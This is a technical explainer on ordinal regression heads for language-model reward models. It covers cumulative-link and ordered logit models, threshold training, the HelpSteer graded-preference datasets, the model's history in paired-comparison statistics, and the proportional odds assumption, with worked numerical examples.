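# Ordinal Regression Heads for Reward Models and the Proportional Odds Assumption

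## What is an ordinal reward head?

An ordinal reward head is an output stage for a reward model that treats human grades as ordered categories. It computes one score for a response and learns the thresholds on the score's scale that separate adjacent grades. Statisticians have long used the same method for school marks, consumer ratings and other human judgments, but its use in reward models is recent. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, developed it for comparisons in which annotators record how much better one response is than another.

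A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. Developers use it to train a policy, the language model they want to improve. The reward model scores the policy's responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers also use the scores without further training, to pick the best of several candidates or to filter a dataset. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming, a simple rule can supply the reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives writing an engaging story as the opposite case, since no rule can verify creativity, pace or plot. The reward for such tasks has to come from human judgements, and a reward model can learn only what the format of those judgements records.

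Most reward models start as a language model that already follows instructions. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a single linear layer, called the head, which turns the network's internal representation of the end of the response into one number. An ordinal head keeps this layer and adds the thresholds. For a five-grade scale, this adds four parameters to a model with several billion.

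### What annotators record

For the simplest kind of label, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. For a rating, the annotator scores a single response. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. For a graded comparison, the annotator picks the preferred response and also records how much better it is.

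In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected graded comparisons of responses that already had ratings, so the two kinds of label can be compared. Annotators chose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or declared neither response valid. Under the written guidelines, "slightly better" covered minor differences and matters of taste, but annotators could not use it if the responses differed in correctness or in following instructions. "Better" meant that one response was clearly better but the other was still appropriate. "Much better" applied when, for example, one answer was correct and the other incorrect.

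Wang and colleagues left zero off the annotation form so that annotators would have to pick a winner. The data still have seven levels, because the team took the three closest annotations for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest integer. Votes of −1, −1 and +1, for example, become 0. About 22% of the pairs received a zero, which can arise only when annotators disagree about the winner, not when they judge the responses equally good. Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs from training as too uncertain. HelpSteer3-Preference repeats the procedure on a larger scale, with 40,476 pairs, and its reward models were also trained without the zeros. Afsharrad and colleagues describe both datasets as having seven levels, and their model includes the middle one.

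How often annotators use each grade depends on who they are and what they read. In the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, which Scale AI annotated, the grades cluster near −2 and +2. In the multilingual part, which a different vendor annotated, they peak near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, but they acknowledge that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Either way, "better" may cover different ranges of quality in different datasets.

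### Three heads side by side

In the formulas below, r is the number the head computes for a response, z is the label, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. In the last row, s is the score, ζₖ is the threshold between grade k and grade k + 1, and F is a cumulative distribution function.

| Head | Label it uses | Formula | Distance between grades |
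|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Winner of a pair | loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) | None, since grades never enter |
| Scalar regression | Rating of one response | loss = (r − z)² | Equal steps, fixed in advance |
| Cumulative-link | Any ordered grade | P(z ≤ k) = F(ζₖ − s) | Learned, through the thresholds |

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. A rating of "slightly better" contributes the same term to the loss as "much better", so the loss ignores the strength of the preference. The fitted difference in rewards measures how reliably people pick the same response, which may not reflect how much better they think it is.

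Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter of two responses that tie in every other respect. If they all follow this rule, the shorter response wins every time, and the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap in rewards grows, even though every annotator marked the difference as slight. An ordinal head has a threshold on either side of "slightly better", so its loss rises when the gap is too wide as well as when it is too narrow.

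Scalar regression keeps the grades but treats them as measurements. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating, and an average makes sense only if the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. Christensen (2016), in *Analysis of ordinal data with cumulative link models*, calls this approach over-confident because it assumes the data contain more information than they do. Christensen's running example is a panel of judges who rate the bitterness of wine from 1 to 5. A wine rated 4 is more bitter than one rated 3, but nobody has shown that the distance from 2 to 3 is half the distance from 2 to 4. Averaging also hides disagreement, since the best prediction is 2 both for a response that everybody rates 2 and for one that half the annotators rate 0 and half rate 4. Linear models are also criticised for eventually predicting values outside the scale, but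 this seems to matter less here, because Wang and colleagues report that their regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4.

The cumulative-link model starts from a small story about the annotator. Each response has a position on a continuous scale of quality, and the annotator perceives that position with some random error. If the perceived quality falls below the first threshold the annotator gives grade 1, if it falls between the first and second thresholds grade 2, and so on up the scale. The network's job is to compute the position, s, which statisticians call the latent score because nobody observes it directly. When the error has distribution F, the chance that s plus the error lands at or below threshold k is F(ζₖ − s), which is the formula in the table. The minus sign makes a higher score push probability toward the higher grades. The probability of one particular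 grade is the difference between two neighbouring values:

P(z = k) = F(ζₖ − s) − F(ζₖ₋₁ − s)

with the outermost thresholds set at minus and plus infinity.

The model uses only the order of the grades, not the numbers attached to them. McCullagh (1980), who set out the general class of these models, saw it as an advantage that they don't require assigning scores to the categories. Training fits the thresholds to the observed grades, using losses described later. However, the basic model uses the same thresholds for every prompt and annotator, so it doesn't account for some annotators grading more strictly than others. It also assumes that the error has the same spread for every response.

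### A worked rating

For example, suppose a five-grade scale has thresholds at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and the network gives a response a latent score of 0.8. If F is the logistic function σ, the probability of grade 1 is σ(−2 − 0.8) = σ(−2.8), or about 0.057. The probability of grade 2 or lower is σ(−0.5 − 0.8) = σ(−1.3), or about 0.214, so the probability of grade 2 itself is about 0.214 − 0.057 = 0.157. The other probabilities follow in the same way.

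| Grade k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζₖ − s | −2.8 | −1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | ∞ |
| P(z ≤ k) | 0.057 | 0.214 | 0.550 | 0.846 | 1 |
| P(z = k) | 0.057 | 0.157 | 0.336 | 0.296 | 0.154 |

Grade 3 is the most likely, as one would expect from a score between −0.5 and 1. But 0.8 is close to the upper end of that interval, and grade 4 comes in only a little behind. Weighting each grade by its probability gives an expected grade of 3.33. (This last step brings the numbers 1 to 5 back in, and with them the equal spacing that the thresholds had avoided. The probabilities themselves do not depend on it.)

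Suppose the annotators had been reluctant to award a 5, and training had put the top threshold at 4 instead of 2.5. For the same response with the same score, the probability of a 5 drops to 0.039, the probability of a 4 rises to 0.411, and the expected grade falls to 3.22. The higher threshold accounts for the annotators' reluctance without changing the score. Scalar regression has no separate parameter for this reluctance, so it has to change the score instead.

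The thresholds are fixed once training ends, so the score alone determines all five grade probabilities, and together they carry no more information about an individual response than the score does. Any two responses that score 0.8 get the same probabilities, even if annotators would agree about one and disagree about the other.

### Links, names and the assumption behind them

Choosing the logistic function for F gives the ordered logit model, and choosing the normal distribution gives the ordered probit. The models are named after their link functions. The link function is the inverse of F and maps probabilities to the latent scale; for the logistic function, it is the logit, or log odds. In most applications the choice makes little difference. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, compared with 1 for the standard normal, so the logit's latent scale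 has to be scaled down before the two models can be compared. If we divide the thresholds and score in the example by 1.81 and switch to the probit, no grade's probability changes by more than 0.03, and the expected grade is still 3.33.

The ordered logit is convenient for reward modelling because it includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. If the latent score is the difference between two responses' rewards, the only grades are lose and win, and the single threshold is zero, then the ordered logit gives the probability of a win as σ(r(first) − r(second)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Moving from win-or-lose labels to graded comparisons can therefore be seen as adding thresholds to a model that developers already use.

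*Order Matters*, a paper on the ordered logit and related models, reports that writers usually trace the ordered logit to three papers published between 1967 and 1974 and, above all, to McCullagh, who called it the proportional odds model. The name refers to the model's central assumption that a change in the input multiplies the odds of exceeding every threshold by the same factor. Agresti (1999) describes this as an identical effect of the predictors on each cumulative probability.

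"Ordinal" is also used more loosely in this field. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model in which a language model assigns a probability to each rating directly, without thresholds or a latent score. Training on pairs raises the probability that the preferred response's rating exceeds the other's. The distribution over ratings can have two peaks, so it can represent a split among annotators. The model doesn't assume proportional odds, but it also lacks the single scale on which an ordered logit places every response.

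### Ratings fix a scale, comparisons fix differences

The cumulative-link formula works for both ratings and graded comparisons, but the score in the formula and the resulting reward mean different things in each case.

With ratings, s is the reward of one response. A score above threshold k means that the response will more likely than not get a grade higher than k, whatever the prompt. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every score and threshold changes no predictions, but a response's position relative to the thresholds is meaningful. A developer who wants to keep only responses that would probably earn a 4 or better can therefore use threshold 3 as the cut-off.

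With comparisons, s is the difference between two rewards, r(x, y) − r(x, y′), where y and y′ are responses to the same prompt x. Seven levels require six thresholds, which mark how large a difference counts as "slightly better" or "much better" but don't show whether either response is good. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same grade probabilities as rewards of −20 and −21. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that one can add any constant to the rewards for a given prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing any comparison probability. Zhao's point is about comparisons in general, and it still holds with thresholds because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

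This indeterminacy shows up in trained models. The rewards from Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the responses in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and they caution that such a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. They recommend regression models for filtering training data by an absolute cut-off, which Bradley-Terry scores do not allow. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also argues that Bradley-Terry rewards offer no trustworthy threshold for acceptance. One option on the HelpSteer2-Preference form, "neither response is valid", gave absolute information, but Wang and colleagues discarded those annotations before training.

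One drawback of ratings is that they are coarse. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference between them in 45.5% of cases. The graded preference and the difference in ratings have a correlation of 0.90, but when Wang and colleagues first tried to derive comparisons by subtracting ratings, the resulting Bradley-Terry models were comparatively weak. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them.

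*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that theory does not require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. It argues that pairs drawn from different prompts can improve annotation quality, because the two responses will on average lie further apart in reward. If enough such pairs connected the prompts, the separate constants for each prompt would no longer cancel, and only one arbitrary constant would remain for the whole dataset. However, annotators would have to make more unusual judgments, such as whether a poem is better as a poem than a proof is as a proof. Every pair in the HelpSteer datasets shares a prompt, so a head trained only on those comparisons cannot determine each prompt's constant, with or without thresholds.

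## How is an ordinal head trained on graded comparisons?

Afsharrad and colleagues train on graded comparisons using an ordered logit whose latent score is the difference in rewards, s = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The same network scores each response separately, and they train the network and the thresholds jointly.

### Six thresholds for seven grades

With K strengths of preference in each direction and a grade of zero, there are 2K thresholds, or six for the HelpSteer datasets. Here a positive grade means that y is the better response. The thresholds are ζ₋₃, ζ₋₂, ζ₋₁, ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃, with no ζ₀, and each carries the number of the grade on its outer side, away from zero. So ζ₁ separates grade 0 from +1, ζ₂ separates +1 from +2, and ζ₋₁ separates −1 from 0. If the band for a grade runs from l to u, the earlier formula for its probability becomes

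P(grade) = σ(u − s) − σ(l − s)

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by 1.

| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | below −3 | −3 to −1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | above 3 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.119 |

The difference of 1 lies in the middle of the band for +1, yet +2 is slightly more likely because its band is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues describe two rules for predicting a grade, which they call equivalent: picking the grade whose band contains s, and picking the most probable grade. In this example the first rule gives +1 and the second gives +2, so the reported accuracy of predicted grades depends slightly on which rule was used.

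The probabilities of the positive grades add up to 0.622, which is the probability that y wins. It loses with probability 0.182, and the remaining 0.195 goes to grade 0. Excluding grade 0, y wins with probability 0.773, whereas Bradley-Terry gives σ(1) = 0.731 for the same difference in rewards. The ordinal model's figure is higher because close calls tend to land in grade 0, and the better response wins more of the comparisons that are left. A reward difference of 1 therefore means something different in the two models.

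The discrepancy disappears when the scale has no zero grade. Six symmetric grades need five thresholds, and the middle one is 0, so the probability of a positive grade is exactly σ(s). A developer who discards the comparisons graded zero in HelpSteer2-Preference, as Wang and colleagues did, could fit this six-grade model without changing the Bradley-Terry probability of a win.

### The two losses

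The negative log-likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's grade. Its slope with respect to s is 1 − σ(u − s) − σ(l − s), which is zero when s is at the midpoint of the band. In the example, the pair with grade +1 is already at its midpoint, so training on it does not change the rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, the same pair would have a slope of −0.269 and would still push the rewards apart. The outermost grades are an exception because their bands have only one edge. Grade +3 has no upper edge, so its loss is −log σ(s − ζ₃), which keeps falling as the gap grows, as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

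The annotations also move the thresholds. Each annotation widens its own band and narrows the neighbouring ones. A threshold settles where the annotations in the two bands it separates pull equally hard in opposite directions.

The all-threshold loss, which Afsharrad and colleagues adapt from work by Rennie and Srebro (2005), checks s against every threshold rather than only the two around the correct band. For each threshold that should lie below s it adds −log σ(s − ζ), and for each that should lie above s it adds −log σ(ζ − s). A prediction that is wrong by four grades therefore pays for four violations. For the same example, with s = 1, the losses are:

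| Annotator's grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 4.02 | 2.85 | 2.24 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 2.13 |
| All-threshold | 9.87 | 5.87 | 3.37 | 1.87 | 1.37 | 1.87 | 3.87 |

With the logistic penalty that Afsharrad and colleagues use, the all-threshold loss has a probabilistic interpretation, although they present it as a method without one. Each of its six terms is the log loss for predicting whether the grade lies above a given threshold, where the predicted probability that it does is σ(s − ζ), as in the ordered logit. If the ordered logit is true, the same rewards and thresholds minimise, on average, both the all-threshold loss and the ordered logit's negative log-likelihood. However, the all-threshold loss is not itself a negative log-likelihood of the data, because it counts each annotation six times.

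The printed formula for this loss conflicts with the printed grade probabilities. In the probabilities, grade +1 lies between ζ₁ and ζ₂, as it does above. In the all-threshold formula, threshold ζₗ should lie below s only if l is less than the grade, so for grade +1, ζ₁ should lie above s. This puts +1 in the same band as 0 and gives the two grades identical losses. It also shifts +2 and +3 inward by one band, leaving no grade for differences above ζ₃. The formula is correct for the negative grades.

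The slip probably comes from the numbering. Afsharrad and colleagues introduce ordinal regression with grades from 1 to 7 and thresholds from 1 to 6. The rule is correct for that numbering but fails once the numbering skips zero. Using "less than or equal to" for positive grades, as the table above does, fixes this. Their theorem on scale, as stated, has the same shift, and their proof about symmetry treats ζ₃ as infinite, but both results hold under the corrected numbering. The slip would matter more if it were also in the training code, because a model trained on the printed rule could not learn to tell "slightly better" from a tie.

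### Keeping the thresholds in order

Gradient descent on the thresholds themselves could push ζ₂ below ζ₁, and the formula would then give grade +1 a negative probability. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by training the gaps between thresholds instead, with each gap written as the exponential of a free parameter so that it stays positive. In the symmetric version, ζ₁ = exp(α₁), ζ₂ = ζ₁ + exp(α₂), ζ₃ = ζ₂ + exp(α₃), and the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones. The thresholds in the example correspond to α = −0.69, 0 and 0.41. The asymmetric version has six parameters, one for the position of the lowest threshold and five for the gaps above it.

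They also tried training the positions directly and moving them back into order after every step, but found the exponential form more robust. With the exponential form, though, a very negative parameter shrinks a band to almost zero width.

Each training step computes the two rewards for every pair in a batch, rebuilds the thresholds from their parameters, and updates the network and the thresholds together. The learning rate is 10⁻³ for the thresholds, a thousand times the network's 10⁻⁶. Updating the thresholds less often did not help once the other settings were right.

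The symmetric version sets ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must have this form if the ordered logit is correct and grade +k at a difference of s is as likely as grade −k at a difference of −s. In the numbering used here, the probability of grade +k or higher at s is σ(s − ζₖ), and the probability of grade −k or lower at −s is σ(s + ζ₋ₖ). The symmetry condition makes these probabilities equal, so ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ.

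The argument for the asymmetric version is less convincing. It is that annotators might be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticising one, because of loss aversion and negativity bias. In the HelpSteer grades, however, the sign records only which of the two positions the better response occupied, so an asymmetry would mean that annotators treat the positions differently. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, derives the same symmetric thresholds by assuming that the order of the two items has no effect.

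If order does have an effect, a model can account for it with fewer parameters than freeing every threshold would require. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes an extension from 1977 that adds one parameter for the advantage of coming first, which in sport is home advantage. In an ordered logit, this parameter would shift all six thresholds by the same amount.

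### What sets the scale

Multiplying every reward and every threshold by the same number c, greater than 1, doesn't change the ranking of responses or the band that each difference falls in, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. In the example, the probability of grade +1 rises from 0.245 to 0.462 when c is 2 and to 0.987 when c is 10. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already lies inside the correct band, this scaling always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as c goes to infinity. Training then has no finite optimum, so the rewards and thresholds can keep growing as long as training continues.

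The theorem holds only if every pair is in its correct band. If the annotator had labeled the example pair +2 instead, the probability of that label at c = 10 would be 0.007, and the pair's loss would keep growing roughly in proportion to c. One such pair is enough to make the total loss eventually rise along this path.

The same thing happens in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. As Butler and Whelan recount, Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist only if the competitors cannot be split into two groups where one won every game against the other. Preference data would usually fail this test if each response's reward were fitted separately. When each response appears in only one comparison, the winners form one group and the losers the other. The scale stays finite in practice because the network shares its weights across pairs, which makes a perfect fit harder, and because training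 stops.

Afsharrad and colleagues found that their thresholds kept growing when nothing restrained them, and they take this as confirming the theorem. But the theorem requires perfect separation, which probably did not hold. One of their ordinal models predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of its training pairs on HelpSteer2, and another did so for about 85% on HelpSteer3. A simpler explanation, which does not require perfect separation, is that the logistic error has a fixed spread, so a network that gets better at predicting the training grades can assign them higher probabilities only by widening the distances.

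Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, which they say ensures a finite optimum. The penalty doesn't apply to the rewards directly, but it limits most of them, because the reward gap for a pair graded +1 or +2 has to stay near a band that can no longer move outward. Pairs graded +3 or −3 have no outer threshold to limit their gaps, so a finite optimum is not strictly guaranteed if the network is flexible enough to widen the gaps on those pairs alone.

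The penalty affects the predictions as well as the units, because shrinking the rewards and thresholds together leaves the spread of the error the same. The penalty can also be large. The squares of the example's six thresholds add up to 23, while guessing all seven grades with equal probability gives a loss of only log 7, or 1.95, per pair. The training algorithm adds the penalty to the loss of each batch. If that loss is an average over pairs, as is common, λ = 1 would make the penalty more than ten times the loss from guessing, and training would shrink the thresholds sharply. The fitted thresholds therefore depend on λ as well as on the annotators. Afsharrad and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best.

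### Choosing the numbers in advance

Before ordinal heads, developers accounted for the strength of a preference by assigning a number to each grade and using it in the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad and colleagues compare three versions of this approach. Meta's Llama 2 team required a larger margin for stronger preferences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the strength, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times. Apple's researchers converted each grade into a soft label, the probability that the preferred response is better. In the table, s is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, and the numbers are listed from the weakest preference to the strongest.

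| Method | Loss for one pair | Numbers chosen in advance | Gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(s) | None | No finite gap |
| Margin | −log σ(s − m) | m = 0, 1, 2, 3 | No finite gap |
| Scaled | −m log σ(s) | m = 1, 2, 3 | No finite gap |
| Soft label | −p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s) | p = 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.62, 1.10, 1.73, 2.94 |
| Ordinal (log-likelihood) | −log[σ(u − s) − σ(l − s)] | None | Midpoint of the band, or no finite gap for the top grade |

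The margin loss is closely related to the ordinal loss. In an ordered logit, σ(s − ζₖ) is the probability of grade k or higher, so a margin m(k) acts as a threshold set by hand, and the margin loss treats "slightly better" as "slightly better or more". The two losses have the same form for the top grade, but for lower grades the ordinal loss also penalizes values of s that are too high.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) still use this method in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, where they train a policy directly on graded comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their default margins are evenly spaced at 1, 2 and 3, and they add a learned scale for each prompt so that the loss can penalize errors less where judgments are noisy. They call their objectives surrogates, "not normalized ordinal likelihoods", and note that an exact model of the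 grades would also need boundaries between them.

A developer cannot learn the margins by minimising the same loss, because the loss always falls when the margin falls, so training would drive every margin to minus infinity. Similarly, a trainable weight in the scaled loss would shrink to zero, and a trainable soft label would move to 0 or 1. A developer can learn thresholds from an ordinal likelihood because the probabilities of the seven grades must add up to one, so a wider band for one grade leaves less room for the others. This seems a better argument for the ordinal approach than the complaint that the older numbers are arbitrary.

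The soft label also has a theoretical justification, although Afsharrad and colleagues list it among the heuristics that lack one. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Liu, Pan and colleagues give each grade a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and assume that a pair's average value across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so the expected loss depends on the labels only through this average, and any grading scale that satisfies the assumption leads to the same optimum as win-or-lose labels.

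Finer grades make the labels less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response in a pair. A win-or-lose label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, scored as 0.5, they might choose a tie with probability 0.4 and a win with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind reduce Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise.

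Annotators' grades may not satisfy the assumption. In the earlier example of two responses that differ only in length, everybody prefers the shorter one but marks it "slightly better", so the average label is 0.75 instead of 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose changing the guidelines so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would give the labels the values the theory requires, but annotators would then estimate how many people agree with them instead of how much better the response is.

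An ordered logit only partly handles this case, because it still predicts that annotators will disagree. With the thresholds in the example, no reward difference gives grade +1 ("slightly better") a probability above 0.245, even if every annotator chooses it. A wider band for that grade would help with this pair, but the model would then predict "slightly better" too often for others.

### How new is the model?

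The statistical model that Afsharrad and colleagues use is much older than their paper, though they call their method the first principled framework for reward modelling with graded preferences and write that ordinal regression methods had not been applied to preference learning. Rao and Kupper published the three-grade version in 1967, as an extension of Bradley-Terry for comparisons that may end in a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference, and so declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some threshold. The probability of a win is σ(s − ζ₁) and the probability of a loss is σ(−s − ζ₁), which is an ordered logit with one symmetric pair of thresholds. If we merge the three positive grades in the worked example, and likewise the three negative ones,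 we get Rao and Kupper's model with a threshold of 0.5, and the probabilities of a win, tie and loss are still 0.622, 0.195 and 0.182.

Davidson's 1970 model, which is not an ordered logit, keeps the odds of a win against a loss exactly as they are in Bradley-Terry and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities. Excluding ties, a reward difference of 1 gives a win probability of 0.731 in Davidson's model and 0.773 in the Rao and Kupper example. But the score no longer acts equally at both thresholds. Raising s by 1 raises the log odds of a win by nearly 1 when a win is very unlikely, but by only about a half when it is very likely. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, classifies Davidson's model as an adjacent-categories model, which compares each grade with the next one instead of splitting the whole scale at a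 threshold.

Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) introduced the extension to any number of grades. It derives a model for the strength of preference from assumptions about random utility and includes ties as a special case. Agresti's version, which is nearly identical to the symmetric model of Afsharrad and colleagues, applies an ordered logit to the difference between two scores, with seven grades from strong preference for one item to strong preference for the other.

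Agresti fitted the model to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs. The estimated thresholds were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40, and the best and worst ribbons differed by 1.94 on the latent scale. For that pair, the model predicts 11.6 strong preferences for the better ribbon, and the secretaries reported 12. The overall fit was good, with a deviance of 49.8 on 53 degrees of freedom, although many cells held only a few responses. Agresti also warned that judgments by the same secretary may not be independent. In that case the estimates are still sound in large samples, but the usual standard errors are invalid. The same problem can arise in datasets where each annotator grades many pairs.

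Afsharrad and colleagues cite none of these papers. They replace Agresti's one parameter per ribbon with a network that can score responses nobody has graded, and they train the thresholds for seven grades jointly with the network. This is useful, but the probability model and its symmetric thresholds were already in the literature.

By 2024, researchers had also applied Rao and Kupper's model to language models. Chen and colleagues used it to train policies on data with ties. They fixed the threshold at log 3, or about 1.10, so that two equally good responses would tie half the time. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted the model to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Using a single threshold for all pairs of chatbots left errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting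 the threshold vary with the chatbots cut those errors about a hundredfold, which is some reason to doubt that one set of thresholds suits every comparison.

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) used the same model to analyze how a dataset without ties biases the estimated reward difference. They assume that annotators who see no difference but must choose pick at random. In the worked example, y would then win 72% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model would estimate a difference of 0.94 instead of 1. With thresholds of ±1.5 around the tie, it would estimate only 0.62. They correct for this by adjusting the reward difference inside the loss, which amounts to adding a margin, so at least one kind of margin can be derived from a model of the annotator. Discarding the ties instead leads to an overestimate. If y wins 77.3% of the remaining comparisons, Bradley-Terry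 gives a difference of 1.23.

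## What does the proportional odds assumption require?

The proportional odds assumption requires that a change in a response multiply the odds of exceeding every threshold by the same factor. If a clearer explanation doubles the odds of a grade above 1, it must also double the odds of a grade above 4. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

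This follows from the formula for the ordered logit. The probability of grade k or lower is σ(ζₖ − s), so the probability of a higher grade is σ(s − ζₖ). Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives

log[P(z > k) / P(z ≤ k)] = s − ζₖ

Adding log 2, or about 0.69, to the score adds the same amount to the log odds at every threshold, which doubles the odds. The table shows this for the earlier five-grade example, where the score was 0.8.

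| Threshold | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of exceeding it, s = 0.80 | 16.4 | 3.67 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Odds of exceeding it, s = 1.49 | 32.9 | 7.34 | 1.64 | 0.37 |
| Probability, s = 0.80 | 0.943 | 0.786 | 0.450 | 0.154 |
| Probability, s = 1.49 | 0.970 | 0.880 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

The chance of exceeding the third threshold rises by 0.17, but the chance of exceeding the first rises by only 0.03, because the response was already very likely to exceed it.

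On a graph of log odds against the score, the thresholds give parallel straight lines with a slope of 1, and moving a threshold only shifts its line. *Understanding and interpreting generalized ordered logit models* (Williams, 2016) explains the idea by splitting the grades in two at each threshold and fitting a separate binary logistic regression to each split. If the assumption holds, the slopes differ only by sampling error. In one invented example, 1,000 men divide evenly among four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while 1,000 women divide 100, 150, 250 and 500. The women's odds of answering above the split are three times the men's at all three splits, so the assumption holds. If the women instead divide 100, 300, 300 and 300, the ratios are 3, 1.5 and about 1.3, so the assumption fails even though the women still agree more than the men.

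### What changes when a network computes the score

In a traditional ordered logit, the score is a weighted sum of measured features such as age and income, and each feature must have the same weight at every threshold. The assumption can appear to fail just because a weighted sum is too simple. Williams mentions a case where adding a squared term was enough to remove the violation. A reward model's network can learn curves and interactions, so it isn't limited to a weighted sum of the measured features.

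However, Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes* that a network of any complexity still makes the proportional odds assumption if it adds a single score to thresholds that are the same for every input. At the other extreme, a network that sets every threshold separately for each input is equivalent to an ordinary classifier, which can give the grades any probabilities.

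The ordered logit has fixed thresholds, so a single score determines the whole distribution over grades. Otherwise, four of the five grade probabilities could vary freely, since the five must add up to one. In the example, the log odds of exceeding grade 1 must be 4.5 higher than the log odds of exceeding grade 4, because the two thresholds are 4.5 apart. The score can depend on the text in any way, but no feature of the text can change that gap.

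Two responses with equal scores therefore get identical grade distributions. If the scores differ, the higher-scoring response has a better chance of exceeding each threshold, which statisticians call having stochastically higher grades. *Bayesian Model Choice in Cumulative Link Ordinal Regression Models* (2015) credits McCullagh with the result that this ordering holds whatever the link function. Stochastic ordering does not imply proportional odds, however. In Williams's second example, the women's answers are stochastically higher than the men's even though proportional odds does not hold, and Agresti notes that adjacent-categories models also imply stochastic ordering.

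Ranking depends on stochastic ordering. In training, each annotation pulls a response's score toward the middle of the annotated grade's band, and at any given score a higher grade pulls further upward than a lower one. If one response's grades are stochastically higher than another's, the pulls on its score balance at a higher point, even if the model has the probabilities wrong. This argument assumes ratings, many annotations and a network flexible enough to give each response its own score. Then a violation of proportional odds that leaves the responses stochastically ordered makes the probabilities wrong but not the ranking. If the distributions cross, so that one response gets more top grades and also more bottom grades, no ranking is right for every purpose.

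Graded comparisons give the network less freedom because the latent score is a difference between two rewards. The reward difference between responses A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so errors in one comparison can affect the fit to others.

### A feature that matters only at some thresholds

Okuno and Harada (2023), in *An interpretable neural network-based non-proportional odds model for ordinal regression*, give the example of restaurant ratings, where hygiene may matter most at the low end and the wine selection at the high end. Similarly, a memorable analogy in an answer to a physics question might raise some ratings from 4 to 5 but not change the rating from a reader who thought the answer was wrong.

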